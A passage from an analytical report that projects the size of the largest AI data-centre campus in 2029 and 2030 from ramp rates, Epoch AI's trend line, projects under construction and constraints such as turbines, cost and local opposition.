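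Seven campuses are too few to measure how much each cause contributed. Both campuses that started in existing buildings also used rented turbines, and both belong to xAI, so the effects of the building, the turbines and the company's willingness to take legal risks cannot be separated. Microsoft owns the chips at two of the other five. A campus in an existing building with grid power, or one built on bare land with rented turbines, would be a useful comparison, but the seven include neither.

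The comparison also includes only successes. The seven campuses are among the largest because they got power, so they are of little use for estimating how often similar plans fail. Project Jupiter in New Mexico is missing from the tables because it has not started. In June 2026, Oracle still expected to deliver it in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues had moved their forecast for first power to 2029 because the project lacked an approved gas pipeline. Later that year, other analysts at SemiAnalysis expected the pipeline in spring 2027.

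Seven cases are enough to show that a campus can grow by more than 50 MW a month on grid power, as New Carlisle did from June 2025 to March 2026. They also show that a single site can sustain growth of 75 MW a month for more than a year, although only one developer has done so thus far.

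## What the ramp rates imply for 2030

The largest single campus will probably have 2 to 4 GW of IT power at the end of 2029 and 3 to 6 GW at the end of 2030, up from about 1.25 GW in late November 2026. If the record for largest campus kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach 17 GW at the end of 2029 and 40 GW at the end of 2030. If today's leading campuses keep adding power at the rates measured so far, they will reach 3 to 6 GW by the end of 2030. No campus under construction is projected to exceed 2.3 GW.

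Each of these figures is the capacity of a single site. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, but it counts Microsoft's expansion next to Abilene separately.

### Extending the record

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It based this on the first six records in the table; the last two came later.

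| Date | Record holder | IT power (MW) | Epoch's trend line (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 237 | 207 |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 | 323 |
| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 | 429 |
| 23 December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 | 648 |
| 23 March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 | 795 |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | 962 |
| 19 October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,278 |
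| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,405 |

Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each record against its date. A straight line on that scale means growth by a constant percentage, in this case a factor of 2.3 a year. Extending it takes one formula:

future power = current power × 2^(months ÷ 10)

The record was about 950 MW in June 2026. The end of 2029 is 42 months later, so the formula gives 950 × 2^4.2 MW, or about 17 GW. For the end of 2030, 54 months later, it gives 950 × 2^5.4 MW, or about 40 GW.

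Small changes in the growth rate make a huge difference over that time. The next table starts from the same 950 MW.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | End of 2029 (GW) | End of 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7× | Top of Epoch's 90% confidence interval | 31 | 83 |
| 2.3× | Epoch's best fit | 17 | 40 |
| 1.9× | Bottom of the confidence interval | 9 | 17 |
| 1.5× | Low end of Epoch's error simulations | 4 | 6 |

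Epoch expects about 80% of its dates to be within six months of the truth. To allow for errors in the data, it ran 10,000 simulations. Each one randomly changed the six records' dates and power figures by errors of the expected size, then refitted the line. In 90% of the simulations, the growth rate was between 1.5× and 2.9× a year.

Data from a longer period suggest somewhat slower growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 leading systems from 2019 to early 2025. The researchers found that power needs doubled about every 13 months, which matches the 1.9× row. They extrapolated from 300 MW at Colossus 1 in March 2025 to 9 GW in June 2030, but doubted that anyone would build a system that large, since no existing industrial site uses that much power.

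The ten-month trend describes the past two years fairly well but is a poor guide to 2030. Its six records span only 22 months, and three of them are steps at New Carlisle whose dates Epoch inferred. Epoch extended the trend only to May 2028.

The trend also implies implausibly fast construction. In 2030, the largest campus would have to add almost 23 GW, or about 1,900 MW a month, which is 25 times Colossus 2's average so far. At 40 GW of IT power, it would be bigger than all the world's AI data centres combined in late 2025, which had about 30 GW according to Epoch AI's research collection *AI energy use*.

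There are early signs that the record is falling behind the line. In late November it was 11% below the line, well within the uncertainty. Since mid-June it has risen by about 55 MW a month, while the line has risen by 80.

Epoch's own projections fall much further behind the line. The line reaches about 4,650 MW in May 2028, when Epoch expects the largest campus to have 2,263 MW. Epoch also fitted a line with a bend to the six past and five projected records combined. Growth after the bend was 1.5× a year, a doubling every 20 months, and the bent line did better than the straight one on a standard statistical test.

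Epoch calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, and one of the five projected records is already out of date. In September, Epoch expected Hyperion to set a record with 1,676 MW in January 2028. It now expects 1,117 MW there at the end of 2028, which would not be a record. But an unannounced campus could still beat the projections.

### Adding power at a constant rate

The measured ramp rates suggest a simpler calculation:

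future power = current power + ramp rate × months

Both leading campuses had slightly less than 1,000 MW in June 2026, so the table starts from 1,000 MW at the end of that month.

| MW per month | Campuses that have grown this fast | End of 2029 (MW) | End of 2030 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta | 2,680 | 3,160 |
| 75 | Colossus 2, since first power | 4,150 | 5,050 |
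| 90 | Colossus 2 up to June 2026; Abilene in summer 2026 | 4,780 | 5,860 |

Starting instead from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW in late November hardly changes the result. At 75 MW a month, the campus would reach about 4,000 MW at the end of 2029 and 4,900 MW at the end of 2030.

The same formula can be turned round to find the ramp rate that a given target requires:

required rate = (target − current power) ÷ months left

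| Target | MW per month from 1,000 MW in June 2026 | MW per month from 1,246 MW in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW by the end of 2030 | 74 | 77 |
| 5 GW by the end of 2029 | 95 | 101 |
| 10 GW by the end of 2030 | 167 | 179 |
| 17 GW by the end of 2029 | 381 | 426 |
| 40 GW by the end of 2030 | 722 | 791 |

A campus that keeps growing at Colossus 2's average rate could therefore reach five gigawatts by the end of 2030. Reaching that size a year earlier would require adding about 100 MW a month for three years, equivalent to finishing one Abilene building every month. Abilene came close to that pace for one summer. Reaching ten gigawatts by the end of 2030 would require more than twice Colossus 2's average rate for four years.

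Constant growth is an optimistic assumption for any one campus, because sites run out of land, power or planned buildings. The Stargate campus in Abilene, for example, tops out at 824 MW with its eight buildings. No campus has yet sustained its ramp for a year and a half.

The assumption may be too cautious for the industry because developers have become faster. xAI added 27 MW a month at its first campus and 75 MW a month at its second. A new campus can also open with a very large first block of capacity.

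Colossus 2, which started with an existing warehouse, has averaged 59 MW a month since land clearing, including its first block. A new campus that broke ground in January 2027 and matched that rate would have about 2.8 GW at the end of 2030. To have the largest campus by then, a newcomer would probably have to build faster than anyone has so far.

### Campuses under construction

The most concrete evidence is what developers are already building. The table lists the four largest projected sites, drawn from Epoch's entries for Fairwater Wisconsin, Hyperion and New Carlisle and from its November ranking. It adjusts their schedules in two ways, based on the delays found in Epoch's November 2025 forecasts. The first adds five months, roughly the average delay. The second multiplies the time remaining after November 2026 by 1.8, because the three campuses that reached a gigawatt took a combined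 23 months instead of the forecast 13.

| Campus | Projected IT power (MW) | Epoch's date | Five months late | Remaining time × 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | May 2028 | October 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Hyperion | 2,064 | December 2029 | May 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 | March 2028 | August 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | December 2028 | May 2029 | Mid-2030 |

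Five months is probably too short a delay for projects still years from completion. Multiplying the remaining time probably overstates the delay, especially for Hyperion, where Epoch's date already includes the wait for the power plants and some buildings could start earlier.

Microsoft's own schedule is slower, with only four of the nine expansion buildings finished by the end of 2028. On that schedule, the Wisconsin campus would have about 1,415 MW at the end of 2028 and would not reach 2,263 MW until 2030. New Carlisle, with 1,925 MW, could then be the largest of the four campuses at the end of 2029. On either schedule, the largest campus would have about 2 GW at the end of 2029 and 2.3 GW a year later.

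That is closer to a minimum than to a forecast. Epoch includes a planned site only when construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion. Its list covers most of what can matter by the end of 2029, because the campuses built from bare land took between 22 and 56 months to pass 600 MW. The list is less complete for 2030, when expansions that developers have not yet started could add a lot of capacity.

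Colossus 2 is the campus most likely to exceed its projected capacity in the database. Epoch AI's August projection ends at 1,531 MW, but xAI has already installed most of that capacity and has no obvious reason to stop there.

### Announced gigawatts

Developers have announced campuses far larger than any in Epoch's database. Meta plans 5 GW at Hyperion. In March 2026, SoftBank broke ground on a campus at a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. The U.S. Department of Energy described the project as a 10 GW data centre with 10 GW of new generation, but by August the plan was for 8 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*.

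These totals are the capacity a site might eventually reach, usually with no completion date. The first phase at Piketon is 800 MW and is targeted for 2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank’s 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure*. If that phase starts at the end of 2028, reaching 8 GW two years later would take 300 MW a month. The gas plants, which would cost about $33 billion, are due by the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026).

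Many announced campuses never get that far. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks 377 proposals of more than 100 MW made since 2021. Uptime expects half of them to go ahead and half of those to reach their planned power, so customers would eventually use about a quarter of the announced total. Of the proposals from 2021 to 2024, 51% were already stalled, delayed, uncertain or cancelled.

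Applying Uptime's figure of one quarter to 8 GW gives 2 GW, about the size of the largest projects in Epoch's database. But that figure is an average over hundreds of projects, and a single campus may fail completely or be built in full. The largest campus in 2030 will by definition be one of the successes. The announcements are best treated as a sign of what developers want and a reason not to rule out 5 GW.

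### What could speed up the growth

Building in parallel offers the most room for faster growth. Meta is putting up nine buildings at once at Hyperion, averaging 229 MW each, whereas Oracle filled Abilene about two smaller buildings at a time. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that a developer may want to test a design in its first buildings before committing to the rest.

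Larger gas plants would help too. One of Entergy's 754 MW plants can supply about 630 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, so a campus growing by 100 MW a month would need a new one every six months. If Entergy gets approval for its seven additional Hyperion plants and builds them all at the same time, enough electricity for 5 GW of IT power could be available in the spring of 2030.

Even then, Meta would have to add about 2.9 GW of servers during 2030 to get from its projected 2,064 MW to 5 GW. That is 245 MW a month, more than three times Colossus 2's average. It could do this only if most of the new buildings were already built but without power, as Meta's tents were in Ohio.

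Epoch argued in a December 2025 newsletter, listed in *AI energy use*, that electricity will hold developers back less than most people expect. xAI gave this argument some support by running a gigawatt campus without a grid connection. The argument is stronger for the industry's total power than for any one site, because a developer short of power in one place can build in another.

### What could slow it down

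The largest gas turbines are sold out until after 2030, so a developer that has not reserved any will have to rely on the grid or on hundreds of smaller machines. Uptime found that two thirds of the campuses proposed in 2025 planned to use only grid power, and it expects this to restrict their growth.

Money becomes a serious limit at these sizes. Epoch's cost estimate for Hyperion works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including chips. At that price, a 5 GW campus would cost $190 billion, a 10 GW campus $380 billion, and the trend's 40 GW campus about $1.5 trillion. Meta has committed much less, $50 billion, to its 5 GW Louisiana campus. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes this as an infrastructure budget, and it comes to $10 billion per gigawatt, about the usual price of the buildings without chips.

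Investors are unlikely to commit such sums all at once. Epoch argues in its article on lead times that they will pay for one expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing investment adds about a year to the time between planning and use, because larger projects need new power plants and eventually new chip factories. In its example, the current trend leads to a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but longer lead times delay this to about 2035. The estimate is rough and covers all of a company's computing rather than one campus, but each campus depends on the same pool of money.

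Local opposition to data centres is growing. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that many jurisdictions already have moratoriums on building them. In Utah, protests and lawsuits have held up Stratos, a planned 9 GW campus that would use more electricity than the rest of the state, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. Its backers now talk of starting with 1.5 GW. Opposition threatens new sites more than campuses that already have land and permits.

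Developers may also have less need for one enormous site. Microsoft already links campuses by fibre, and Epoch has sketched a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites. Epoch still expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they train that way, so the option of splitting training across sites casts more doubt on a 10 GW campus than on one of 3 or 4 GW.

Better chips have a similar effect. Epoch projects 5.2 million H100-equivalents at Hyperion from 2,064 MW, which is more than twice as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2 has now. A company could therefore keep expanding its computing capacity quickly even if the power capacity of its largest campus grew much more slowly. These projections depend on which chips the owner buys, and Epoch revises them often. On 30 October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the projected computing capacity of a campus in Cedar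 Rapids, Iowa, by 39%.

### The likely range

The estimated range for the largest campus at the end of 2029 is about 2 to 4 GW. The lower end is based on the campuses under construction, after allowing for delays. Colossus 2 would reach the upper end, 4 GW, if it kept adding 75 MW a month. Nearly all the power equipment for a campus larger than that would already need to be on order.

The range for the end of 2030 is wider, at 3 to 6 GW. Reaching 3 GW would take growth of only 40 MW a month at one of today's gigawatt campuses, or moderate expansion of a project now under construction. Reaching 6 GW would require Colossus 2 to add 90 MW a month for four more years, or most of Hyperion's expansion to arrive on schedule. The upper figure also matches the slowest growth in Epoch's simulations, 1.5× a year. A 10 GW campus by then is very unlikely, and the 40 GW implied by the trend can be ruled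 out for practical purposes.

Colossus 2 could soon show that this range is too low. If Musk is right that the campus will double within about a month, it will have roughly 2.5 GW in early January 2027, more than Epoch projects for any site through 2029. Adding 75 MW a month from there would bring it to 5.2 GW at the end of 2029 and 6.1 GW at the end of 2030. Musk's January 2026 gigawatt claim was far too high, so this one needs checking against satellite images from early 2027, which should show whether the campus has cooling for another 1,200 MW.
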